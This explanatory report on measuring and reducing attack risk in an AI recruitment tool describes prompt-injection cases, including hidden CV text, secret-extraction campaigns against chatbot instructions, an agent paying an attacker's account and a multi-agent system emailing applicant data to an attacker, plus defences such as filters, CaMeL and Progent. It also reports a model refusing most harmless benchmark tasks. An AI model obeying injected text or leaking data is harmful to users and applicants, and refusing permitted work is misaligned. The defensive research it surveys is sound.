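The calculation is more complicated when some targets are more vulnerable than others. Suppose attacks on 100 job openings succeed 1% of the time on average. If every opening is equally vulnerable, 1,000 attempts on each will almost certainly succeed at all of them. But if one opening is completely vulnerable and the other 99 are immune, attacks will succeed only at that one, however many attempts the attacker makes.

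Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 159 harmful requests in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They estimated each request's success rate from 100 attempts and used it to predict the result of 1,000. The predictions were too low by 12 percentage points on average. This method assumes that a request that fails 100 times will never succeed. When they instead estimated how vulnerability varied across all the requests, the average error fell to 1.7 points.

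These predictions still assume that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success and learns enough from each failure to double it. They will succeed within ten attempts about 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an attacker who learns nothing. A test of only first attempts would give the same result for both attackers.

For this reason, Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages. To get a second trial, testers have to start again with a different person or program that has no information from the first campaign. A provider whose red team fails after 1,000 connected attempts therefore can't claim a limit of 3/1,000. Even many separate campaigns measure a model's resistance only to attackers like those on the red team, and the tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed that a model can look almost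 immune until a stronger attacker tries.

### When attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. The second is that the tests must measure those quantities accurately. The paper compares a breach of the first condition to a medical study that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

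One of their cases is a published comparison of two ways to make the model Llama 2 13B Chat answer harmful requests, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request, used a program to pick the most promising, and checked whether that one was harmful. For the second, they generated one response. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 would contain at least one harmful response 98% of the time. So the gap between 89% and 31% doesn't show which method is better.

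Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without using any attack. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes responses more random, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% with about the same number of tries. The two studies judged success slightly differently, but much of that method's apparent power may have come from repeated tries.

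Which of two methods is more successful can even depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found one method that was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

A comparison can fail the second condition if the judge, usually another model, makes different errors on different systems. Suppose the true attack success rate is 50% on each of two systems. On the first, the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. On the second, the figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The first system looks clearly worse, even though the judge is 80% accurate on both.

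The test questions can be flawed too. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. A model that answered it helpfully would have looked less safe.

To compare its tool with a competitor's, the provider should use the same CVs, attackers and number of attempts for both. Someone should also manually check a sample of the judge's decisions on each tool.

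### Assembling the evidence in an assurance case

No single test covers everything the provider wants to claim, so the provider must combine test results with other evidence. It can do this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The main claim is at the top, more specific claims are under it, and the evidence is at the bottom. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that safety cases and security cases are both types of assurance case, so the provider can use the same format for accidents and attacks.

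*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to the 1970s, when engineers began to require an argument for how a system's design and tests together made it safe. A bad argument can be dangerous. *CoDefeater* (2024) mentions a major aviation accident after the failure of a low-altitude warning system, which investigators attributed to incomplete and flawed reasoning in the safety case.

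In a short case for the recruitment tool, the main claim is that at most five honest applicants a year lose their places on a shortlist because of hidden text in CVs.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 300 applicants a year hide text | A detector flagged 200 CVs last year | The detector may have missed some |
| At most 1% of them gain a place | None of 300 test CVs gained one | The test CVs may be too similar to one another |
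| **Weakest link:** applicants keep using the methods that testers tried | Testers copied the methods from last year's flagged CVs | Someone may publish a new method |
| The tool in use is the one that testers tried | The provider keeps a record of versions | The supplier may change the model without notice |

If all four supporting claims are true, at most three honest applicants a year (1% of 300) lose their places, which is within the limit of five. But the third claim is weak. If a new method became popular, as in the earlier example, 600 people could lose their places.

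Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. Even if applicants were about to switch to a new method, the testers would have seen no failures with the old ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the 300 clean trials are no evidence for the third claim, and 3,000 more of the same kind wouldn't be either. The provider would do better to pay a red team to look for new methods. It could also limit the main claim to methods known at the time of the test and tell employers about that limit.

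A defeater is a doubt that could undermine part of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for defeaters deliberately, as safety engineers search for hazards, because people building a case for their own system tend to notice what supports it. One defeater here is that the main claim covers only hidden text. The adaptive attacker in the earlier example still often beat this version of the tool, presumably with visible wording, so the tool would be easy to manipulate even if the whole case were sound.

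In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each defeater. It includes who raised the doubt and why, which part of the system it affects, what risk remains after any repair, and what should prompt another review. For the third claim, a careers-forum post about a new method could prompt that review. The researchers tried the format on only two systems, so it isn't yet clear how much it helps reviewers.

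Someone has to keep the case up to date. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), engineers designed safety cases for predictable systems built to a specification, but AI systems are fundamentally different. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) expect some attacks to succeed whatever the developer does. They would therefore judge a case partly by how well the developer responds, which includes adding each new attack to the case and reassessing the precautions.

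A confidence score for the whole case can be much lower than the scores for its individual claims. If the provider were 95% sure of each of the four supporting claims, and the claims were independent, it would be only about 81% sure (0.95⁴) that all four were true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) scored a small part of a case about criminals misusing AI for hacking. They needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to be 95% confident in the conclusion. They doubt that anyone could reach such levels when the components include judgements about the future. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could make the target easier to reach.

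*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler score, the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, such as "seven out of nine". The score avoids invented probabilities, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as the chance of a new attack method. For the recruitment tool, plainly stating the weakest point in the argument would be more useful than either score.

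### Are tests nearly worthless?

Kaur accepts that safety tests have problems like these but disagrees with some critics' conclusion that the tests are therefore close to worthless. The examples in this field mostly support Kaur's position.

A test can refute a claim. If the provider claims that hidden text never changes a shortlist, one repeatable counterexample is enough to refute it. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming from their criticism when its purpose is to show that a failure is possible or to reveal unexpected failures. A claim about a rate is harder to refute. If the provider claims that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, one success in 300 attempts is compatible with that claim, so the provider would need more trials before giving it up.

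Tests can also rank designs under equal conditions. The same adaptive attacker beat the unprotected tool in 40 of 50 rounds and the version that discards invisible text in 20 of 50, a difference much too large to be chance. Detecting small differences between low failure rates takes far more requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a harm rate of 1%, testers need about 3,700 requests for each version. With the 520 requests in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

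For frequent harms, modest tests are often enough. The table gives the number of independent clean trials that testers need in order to rule out a given harm rate with 95% confidence, from Kaur's calculations:

| Harm rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight test sets that Kaur examined had at least 299 items, which is enough to test for harms that occur once in a hundred uses. The largest had 2,100, far too few to test for harms that occur once in ten thousand.

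An ordinary test can easily detect the recruitment tool's most common failure, wrongly rejecting about 5% of qualified applicants. But the odd phrase that gives any CV a top score is far too rare for such a test to find. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that developers admit that clean test results can't establish safety and state what other evidence they rely on. For the recruitment tool, that evidence could include an analysis of how much damage one wrong score can do before a recruiter notices.

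## Which precautions work, and what do they cost?

Tests can't rule out every failure, so the provider needs precautions that limit the damage from failures it missed, as well as precautions that stop known attacks. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 sorts measures by five aims (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control) and states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. The table groups precautions by where they act, which largely determines what they can do. The examples are invented.

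| Where the precaution acts | In the recruitment tool | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Data and suppliers | The provider records who changed past hiring decisions | Prevent, detect |
| Inside the model | The developer trains the model on CVs with hidden instructions | Prevent, resolve |
| Inputs and outputs | The software discards invisible text | Prevent, detect |
| Outside the model | The tool has no means of sending email | Prevent, control |
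| Human review | Recruiters read a sample of low-scoring applications | Detect, control |
| Monitoring and response | The provider restores an earlier version and rescores applicants | Detect, respond, resolve |

Under the draft, when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure instead if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. A provider that builds on another company's model will probably need this option, since it often can't retrain the model.

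### Checks on data and suppliers

A provider can inspect its training data or trace where the data came from. Inspection works poorly against small amounts of poison. In the experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues, about 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour. If a collection of a million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 22% chance of including one, and the person reading the sample would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

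Tracing is more promising for the recruitment tool. If the provider keeps a protected copy of past hiring decisions and a record of every change, it can find a former employee's alterations even when each altered decision looks reasonable.

A digital signature on a supplier's model shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but not that the supplier's training data was clean. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the provider can't check the file and has to rely on the contract and on rescoring its fixed set of CVs.

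These checks can also make the tool less fair. A program that discards unusual training records as possible poison may discard CVs with odd layouts or phrasing typical of second-language writers, and the model would then learn even less about those applicants. Someone should review the discarded records.

### Training the model to resist attack

Adversarial training makes a model less accurate on unaltered pictures and requires more computation. In the RobustBench ranking, the model that Mądry and colleagues trained this way is nearly 8 percentage points less accurate on such pictures than the ordinary model. Training requires more computation because the developer has to search for a harmful change to each training image every time the model learns from it. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation.

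Developers can train language models to ignore injected instructions in a similar way. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two methods on five models that reason before they answer. Both use pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains an injection. Output training teaches the model to write the answer it would have given to the clean prompt. Activation training teaches the model to match the internal values it would have had, just before it starts to reason, with the clean prompt.

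The attacker was a small model trained by trial and error against each target, with eight attempts per task. It succeeded on nearly every task against the undefended models. On GPT-OSS-20B, at least one attempt worked on 57.4% of tasks after output training and on 37.0% after activation training. Fixed attacks reversed this order. On one benchmark, they succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have picked the method that did worse against the trained attacker.

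Neither method worked on Gemma-4-E4B. The trained models mostly performed almost as well as the originals on ordinary tasks, though activation training usually reduced performance slightly more than the other method.

Shah and colleagues tested small models, not agents, and the attacker only had to make the models begin their answer with a particular word. Like those models, the recruitment tool reads one document and gives one answer, so the setting is fairly similar. An attack success rate of 37% would be much too high for the recruitment tool, because hundreds of applicants could copy a text that worked.

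### An output filter that leaked nothing

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. They put three secrets into a chatbot's hidden instructions: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the most successful ones and rewrote them for the next round. The table shows the longest campaigns against the eight configurations with some protection. "Broken" means a leak score of at least 0.9 out of 1, which normally requires all three secrets.

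| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| Input filter (fixed patterns, plus a model that looks for attacks) | Broken in round 39 |
| Rules telling the model never to reveal secrets | Broken in round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Broken in round 84 |
| Developer's instructions ranked above the user's | Broken in round 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | Broken in round 277 |
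| All of the above together | 23 small leaks in 5,000 attacks |
| Output filter, alone or with all of the above | No leaks |

The output filter is ordinary software that blocks a response if it contains text from the hidden instructions. Because it only searches for matching text, an attacker can't persuade it to make an exception. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. (Deep and colleagues describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000, but give the total as 15,000.)

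The count of zero leaks may be too low, because the filter and the scoring program both relied on text searches. If the chatbot had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, both could have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but they don't report how often the filter blocked legitimate answers. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

The conclusion that every defence relying on the model broke is true of each defence alone, but in that campaign the combined defences kept all three secrets from leaking in full, even without the output filter. Their worst leak scored 0.1, and a complete secret would have scored at least 0.3.

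The result probably won't carry over to the main risk in recruitment. A filter can find a token because the provider knows exactly what the token looks like. The recruitment tool produces a score, and an 87 looks the same whether or not someone cheated to get it. An output filter could stop the tool from repeating its scoring instructions word for word, but a paraphrase might be enough for a competitor. Passwords and tokens are easier to protect because the provider can keep them out of the model's instructions, as Deep and colleagues recommend.

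### Filters on what the model reads

Input filters must detect attacks that could take almost any form. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using an adaptive attacker that could see only how often its texts worked. These are some of the results for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is easy to attack. The attack figures are shares of 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

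| Defence | Mechanism | Honest tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Tells the model to ignore instructions in data | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that look like attacks | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Uses a second model to remove injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
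| Progent | Checks each action against a list of permitted ones | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive actions whose details come from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before the agent reads any data | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive figure is sometimes lower because Ma and colleagues required the attacker to write something new each time, whereas a real attacker could use whichever text worked best. The attacker also had only six rounds of rewriting, far less effort than Google DeepMind's team of agents put in, so these rates may be too low.

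PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but missed many adaptive ones that didn't look like instructions. In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill. The attacker had rewritten the bill to list the attacker's account as the new payment address, much as a real invoice might list a new address. PIGuard passed the bill on unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

The same weakness would matter in recruitment. Most of the CVs that Zhang and colleagues flagged contained hidden skills or experience, not instructions. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) points out that applicants can also hide repeated keywords. A filter that looks for instructions would miss this material, but software that discards all invisible text would remove it.

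Filters also remove information the agent needs. With PIGuard, an agent built on DeepSeek-v4-Flash still completed all its banking tasks, but its success on travel tasks fell from 80% to 5%, probably because hotel and restaurant reviews are full of advice, which can resemble instructions. Honest CVs also contain sentences that resemble instructions, such as "please contact my former manager".

*ResumeShield*, a defence designed for CVs, filters the applicant's text in three stages, then places it in a marked section that the employer instructs the model to treat as data. On an artificial set of CVs, it detected 94.4% of the attacks and flagged no clean CVs. At that rate, it would miss about 11 of the 200 CVs with hidden text that the invented employer receives each year. Real CVs are messier, and a filter could mistake harmless leftovers such as watermark fragments for an attack. The marked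 section also depends on the model following the employer's instruction, as did the markers that failed in round 84.

### Limits outside the model

Another approach is to assume that some attacks will fool the model, and to limit what it can then do. The simplest way is to give the model only the tools it needs. If the recruitment tool can't send email, hidden text can't make it email the applicants' details to anyone, and leaving email out has no drawback if the tool never needed it.

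CaMeL, a 2025 design, is for agents that do need such tools. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to invite every applicant who scores above 80. A "privileged" model uses this request alone to write a short program that gets a score for each CV and invites the applicants who qualify. A "quarantined" model with no access to tools then reads the CVs and returns the scores. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block an action that breaks a rule, such as sending private data to an outsider.

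Hidden text can't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the CV. But it may still cause the quarantined model to return a score of 95, which would get the applicant an invitation. CaMeL's scope explicitly excludes attacks that only distort what a model writes, so it would protect the applicants' data much better than it would protect the ranking.

Agents that are each protected by CaMeL can also fail when they work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three such agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants. The database contained an attacker's instruction, which ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent put this summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker's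 address. Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by making agents pass data separately from requests. Averaged over five models, fixed attacks succeeded in 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the repair.

CaMeL makes agents less useful because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. It can't adjust if a file has an unexpected format, and it can't carry out a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the data determines the actions. The measured cost varies a lot:

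- CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as much text.
- Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points over five models on a set of industrial tasks, but only 13.4 for the two strongest models.
- Ma and colleagues found that completed tasks fell from 70.2% to 40.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The adaptive attack had succeeded in only 1.8% of cases without any defence, and CaMeL reduced this to 0.5%.

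The Claude Haiku 4.5 result would be a poor trade-off for most users, but perhaps not for a bank, where one successful attack could cost more than thousands of failed tasks. The loss seems to shrink as models get better at planning, so figures from older models probably overstate it for the newest ones.

### The first adaptive tests of outside limits

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke restricted an agent's actions from outside. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent to find out whether such restrictions hold up better. In Progent, a language model writes a list of permitted actions for each task and may update it as the agent works. Ordinary software blocks any action not on the list. The attacker knew this design and disguised the harmful action as a routine step, hoping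 the model would add it to the list.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. This may be due more to a weakness in the attack than to Progent's strength, because disguising the action probably also made the agent less likely to carry it out. The researchers, who work for a company that builds security tools for agents, tried one kind of adaptive attack on one weak model. They claim only that the result is consistent with outside limits being harder to beat. Ma and colleagues also had little success against Progent, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

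In the office tasks included in that average, the undefended agent ignored every attack, so Progent had nothing to prevent. Yet adding it cut the share of completed tasks from 56.3% to 28.5%. The small model that wrote the permissions may partly explain the drop. When a stronger model wrote them, Ma and colleagues measured drops of at most about 7 points on four of the five models. But on a second, more open-ended set of tasks, agents completed fewer than 7% of tasks with Progent, compared with 47% and 37% without it.

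Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agent normally makes five two-second calls per task, one after another, and scoring 20,000 applications costs €400 a year. With 15 times as many calls, each task would take two and a half minutes instead of ten seconds, and the yearly cost would rise to €6,000. The extra cost might be acceptable. Nobody would notice the delay if the tool ran overnight, but a recruiter waiting for a reply would.

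### Human review

Some tasks require letting outside text decide an action. If a user asks an agent to add any meeting requests in their email to their calendar, the emails have to determine the entries. Narisetty and colleagues explain that the usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve each action, but that people get tired of approving things and an attacker can try to fool them too. Approval works better when it is rare and the person sees the information they need to decide. For example, a recruiter who checks a flagged CV should see the extracted text next to the page, because the page alone looks normal.

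Reviewing low-scoring applications is mainly a precaution against accidents. With version A of the tool from the earlier example, recruiters would never open about 15,400 of the 20,000 applications, including 200 from qualified people. If recruiters read 1,000 of the unopened applications at random, they would find about 13 of the 200. At five minutes per application, this would take 83 hours, or more than six hours for each qualified applicant found. Reading only the applications just below the cut-off would probably find more qualified people per hour, but it could miss a good CV that the extraction software had garbled, because that CV might score close to zero.

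Sending suspicious CVs to a recruiter gives applicants who hide text a human reader, which honest applicants with low scores do not get. If applicants found out, the precaution would encourage the behaviour it was meant to stop. The provider can avoid this by removing the hidden text, rescoring the CV and treating it like any other.

### Monitoring, response and rollback

A defence that eventually fails can still be useful if it fails slowly enough for someone to notice. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, the attacker usually made little progress for many rounds, then suddenly extracted nearly everything. The strongest defence that relied on the model lasted about 2,770 messages. A provider who watched for this pattern could suspend a trial account long before then. The provider would have to act well before 250 messages, because every configuration without the output filter had leaked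 something by that point.

Monitoring is much weaker against an applicant, who sends one CV and leaves no trail of failed attempts. The provider has to look for patterns across applicants, such as the same unusual phrase in 30 CVs or a jump in the share of top scores. A jump could also have an accidental cause, such as a supplier's update, so the security team and the people responsible for accuracy should receive the same alerts.

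Once the provider has confirmed an attack, it can pause the shortlists, restore an earlier version of the tool and rescore everyone in the open hiring rounds. To do this, it must have kept the old model, instructions and extraction software, as well as the original CVs. If the supplier has retired the old model, the provider needs a substitute it has already tested.

Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version didn't have the same weakness. It can also bring back errors that the update corrected. According to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, organisations that follow ETSI's standard should treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security measures. The same reassessment would make sense for a rollback.

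Repairing the damage from one attack doesn't rule out another. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an organisation that secures the systems affected by a data breach but may remain exposed through weaknesses it hasn't yet fixed.

### When a precaution helps one team and hurts the other

Detailed explanations could reveal extraction errors that nobody would otherwise discover. If a rejected applicant learns that the tool found no evidence of a required certificate, they can point out that it is on page two of their CV. But an applicant who learns exactly how many points each phrase is worth can write a CV to suit the tool.

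The evidence on how much attackers gain from such information is mixed. Gemini 4 Argon withstood fewer attacks when the attacker could read its reasoning. But when Ma and colleagues gave their attacker the reason for each failure along with PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker seems to have focused on getting past the filter and written texts that steered the agent less effectively. Learning which individual tasks an attack had worked on helped more, raising the success rate on travel tasks from 8.6% to 15.7%. For the recruitment tool, this suggests telling applicants about missing requirements once the round has closed, without showing them scores they could use for practice.

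Keeping records creates a similar conflict. The provider needs old CVs to rescore applicants after an error and logs to investigate an attack, but any stored CV could be stolen. A fallback that protects honest applicants can also help attackers. If the tool passes every unreadable file to a recruiter, an attacker could submit hundreds of them to keep the recruiters busy.

Models can also refuse too often. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a test with no attacks. They suspect that it recognised a well-known security benchmark and refused more often as a result, so it may refuse much less in ordinary use. The count of 52 presumably covers more than one set-up, because the model completed 69.1% of the tasks without CaMeL.

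### Why a learned weakness is harder to patch

If the extraction software passes on white text, a programmer can find the responsible lines of code, change them and check that the fault is gone. A trained model's reaction to a phrase depends instead on a huge number of parameters that also produce its other answers, so developers can't easily remove one reaction without affecting others. They also can't list all the phrases that cause the same reaction.

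An additional problem is that programmers can't stop prompt injection the way they stopped SQL injection, by separating instructions from data. Narisetty and colleagues explain that ordinary language lacks the formal grammar that distinguishes the two in a database query.

Retraining changes the model itself and can protect against attacks that resemble the training examples, but it doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker can start a new search against the retrained model. The provider would also have to repeat its tests of correct functioning, and if the model belongs to a supplier, the provider may have to wait for the supplier to retrain it. Retraining is the more direct remedy for poisoned data, if someone can identify the bad records and start again from a model that wasn't trained on them.

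A filter is much faster. If a phrase that gives any CV a top score appears on a careers forum in the morning, the provider could block it by the afternoon. The model would still have the weakness, and applicants would soon try other wordings, so the filter mostly gives the provider time to make a better repair.

Withdrawing the tool stops every attack on it. The recruiters would then have to read all 20,000 applications themselves. At five minutes each, that takes about 1,670 hours a year, roughly one person's full-time work. A partial withdrawal may be enough. The employer could replace uploaded CVs with a typed form, which removes white text and most layout errors. Or it could keep the scores but have recruiters read every application in rounds where the shortlist looks suspicious.

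None of this restores an interview that an honest applicant has already lost, so the employer would still have to reopen the affected rounds. If the provider retires the tool, it also has to dispose of the model, the stored CVs and the settings securely, because someone could otherwise exploit the leftover data. Management Solutions lists secure disposal among the standard's requirements.

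## How are precautions chosen, and when is the remaining risk acceptable?

Engineers who design machines and medical devices start from an order of preference for precautions, and Article 9 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, follows the same order. The provider first removes or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds protective measures against the risks it can't eliminate. Last, it gives users information and, where appropriate, training.

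For a paper shredder, this means first making the slot too narrow for a hand, then adding a switch that stops the blades when someone opens the lid, and only then printing a warning. The warning comes last because it works only if people read and obey it every time, while the narrow slot works even if nobody is paying attention. Design changes are also preferable against attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording an attack until a filter misses it, but a design change can remove the route that every version takes.

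The order has exceptions, because a design change can remove what makes a product useful. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) mentions an electrosurgical device, which surgeons use to cut tissue with an electric current. Lowering the power would reduce the risk of burns, but below a certain level the device would no longer work.

### Three ways to stop hidden instructions

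The figures in this recruitment tool example are invented. Under the earlier pessimistic assumption, 200 of the 20,000 applications contain hidden instructions, and 60 of those applicants unfairly gain a place on a shortlist. The provider considers a filter that stops 90% of these applications, so 6 applicants would still gain a place unfairly. The filter would also flag 0.5% of the 19,800 honest applicants, or 99 people.

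If the employer automatically rejects every flagged CV, it prevents 54 unfair gains and turns away 99 honest applicants. Even if the filter missed nothing, it would prevent only 60 unfair gains, so at this false-alarm rate automatic rejection always harms more people than it protects.

If a fifth of the 99 are qualified, as in the whole pool of applicants, most would have failed anyway and only about 20 lose an interview they deserved, which is fewer than 54. The comparison therefore depends on whether the provider counts lost interviews or people who never got fair consideration. The employer can avoid the problem by having recruiters review the 279 flagged CVs, 180 with hidden instructions and 99 without. At five minutes each, the review takes 23 hours a year. The recruiters clear the honest applicants, remove the hidden text from the other CVs, and send them all back for scoring.

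If applicants learn about the filter and adapt, so that it stops only 40% of the hidden instructions, 36 unfair gains remain. Automatic rejection would then turn away 99 honest people to prevent 24 unfair gains. Even if we counted only the 20 qualified people, there would be almost no benefit.

The third option is a design change that gives the model only the text a recruiter would see. The software makes a picture of each page and reads the text from the picture, so white text on a white page never reaches the model. Applicants can still put persuasive wording in plain view, but they risk a recruiter noticing it. If 50 of the 200 try this and 30% of them succeed, 15 unfair gains remain.

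| Option (all figures invented) | Unfair gains, current methods | Unfair gains after applicants adapt | Honest applicants rejected by the precaution | Recruiters' time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 60 | 60 | 0 | None |
| Filter with automatic rejection | 6 | 36 | 99 | None |
| Filter with human review | 6 | 36 | 0 | 23 hours, or 15 after applicants adapt |
| Model sees only visible text | 0 | 15 | 0 | None |

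The zeros are too low, because tired recruiters will wrongly reject a few of the honest applicants they review, and software that reads text from pictures also makes mistakes.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Someone has to decide whether 6, 15 or 36 unfair gains a year are acceptable. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges it. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, lets the provider set the acceptable levels.

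The draft has separate processes for setting criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk. Both are necessary because small risks add up. Suppose the provider accepts any single risk that causes at most 50 applicants a year to lose an interview. If the tool has six risks that each cause 40 applicants a year to lose one, the provider would accept each risk, even though 240 applicants a year would lose an interview in total.

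A total can also hide who is harmed. If most of the 99 honest applicants the filter flags used the same CV template for blind applicants, the precaution might be discriminatory, even though 99 is only 0.5% of honest applications. The draft has an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and Article 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. An employer that recruits apprentices will have applicants under 18. The provider could therefore set a limit for each group as well as for the total.

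The provider has a conflict of interest because a loose limit saves it money, while applicants bear the consequences. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who wrote about the drafts of the AI Act, argue that deciding whether a risk is acceptable always involves values. They want regulators to give detailed guidance or take part in the decision, and they want affected people to have a real say. The European Parliament had proposed that providers involve experts and external stakeholders in reducing risks "when relevant". The final Article 9 leaves this out, so it gives applicants no formal role.

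Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, expects standards bodies and regulators to develop, over time, acceptable levels for harms such as bias. A provider that needs a limit now will have to choose one itself.

Before testing begins, the provider could still show its proposed limits to employee representatives, disability organisations and a few former applicants, and record their objections. They would probably disagree with one another. The provider couldn't safely show them every attack that still works, but they don't need those details to discuss how many honest people the tool may turn away. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that developers record the options they considered and the reasons for their choices. It also recommends that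 they publish much of this documentation, but allows them to leave out details such as security vulnerabilities.

### Weighing cost against expected loss

There are several rules for deciding how much protection is enough. Economists usually recommend spending on security only as long as each extra euro reduces expected loss by at least a euro. This rule prevents both overspending and underspending, and lets a provider compare very different precautions on one scale.

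Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the best-known version in 2002. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, they showed that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss for two broad classes of relationship between spending and the probability of a breach.

A simple case shows where the number comes from. Let *v* be the probability of a breach without extra spending, *L* the loss it would cause and *z* the amount spent. Suppose every additional euro lowers the probability by the same proportion, so that the expected loss falls from *vL* to *vLe*^(−α*z*), where α measures how effective the spending is. The total cost is

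*vLe*^(−α*z*) + *z*.

The sum of security spending *z* and the remaining expected loss is lowest when α*vLe*^(−α*z*) = 1, which gives *z* = ln(α*vL*)/α. As a share of the original expected loss *vL*, this is ln(*k*)/*k*, where *k* = α*vL*. The share is highest when *k* = *e*, where it equals 1/*e*, or about 37%. The best amount to spend is therefore at most 37% of the expected loss, and often much less. This limit does not hold for every kind of breach. Jan Willemson showed that relaxing one of Gordon and Loeb's conditions can raise the best amount to as much as 100% of the expected loss.

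To apply the rule to the recruitment tool, suppose each unfair gain wastes an interview that costs €200. The filter costs €1,000 a year, recruiters' time costs €40 an hour, and the design change costs €5,000 a year.

| Option (all figures invented) | Net saving per year, current methods | Net saving per year after applicants adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with automatic rejection | €9,800 | €3,800 |
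| Filter with human review | €8,870 | €3,200 |
| Model sees only visible text | €7,000 | €4,000 |

On current figures, automatic rejection saves the employer the most, because turning away 99 honest people has no noticeable cost to the employer. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) describes the loss in the model as a loss "to the firm". Gordon and colleagues later extended the model to include costs to others. If the employer does the same here, and counts each interview that an honest applicant loses as a cost of more than about €310, the design change ranks first even with current methods. But somebody has to choose this figure, and the applicants have no part in the calculation.

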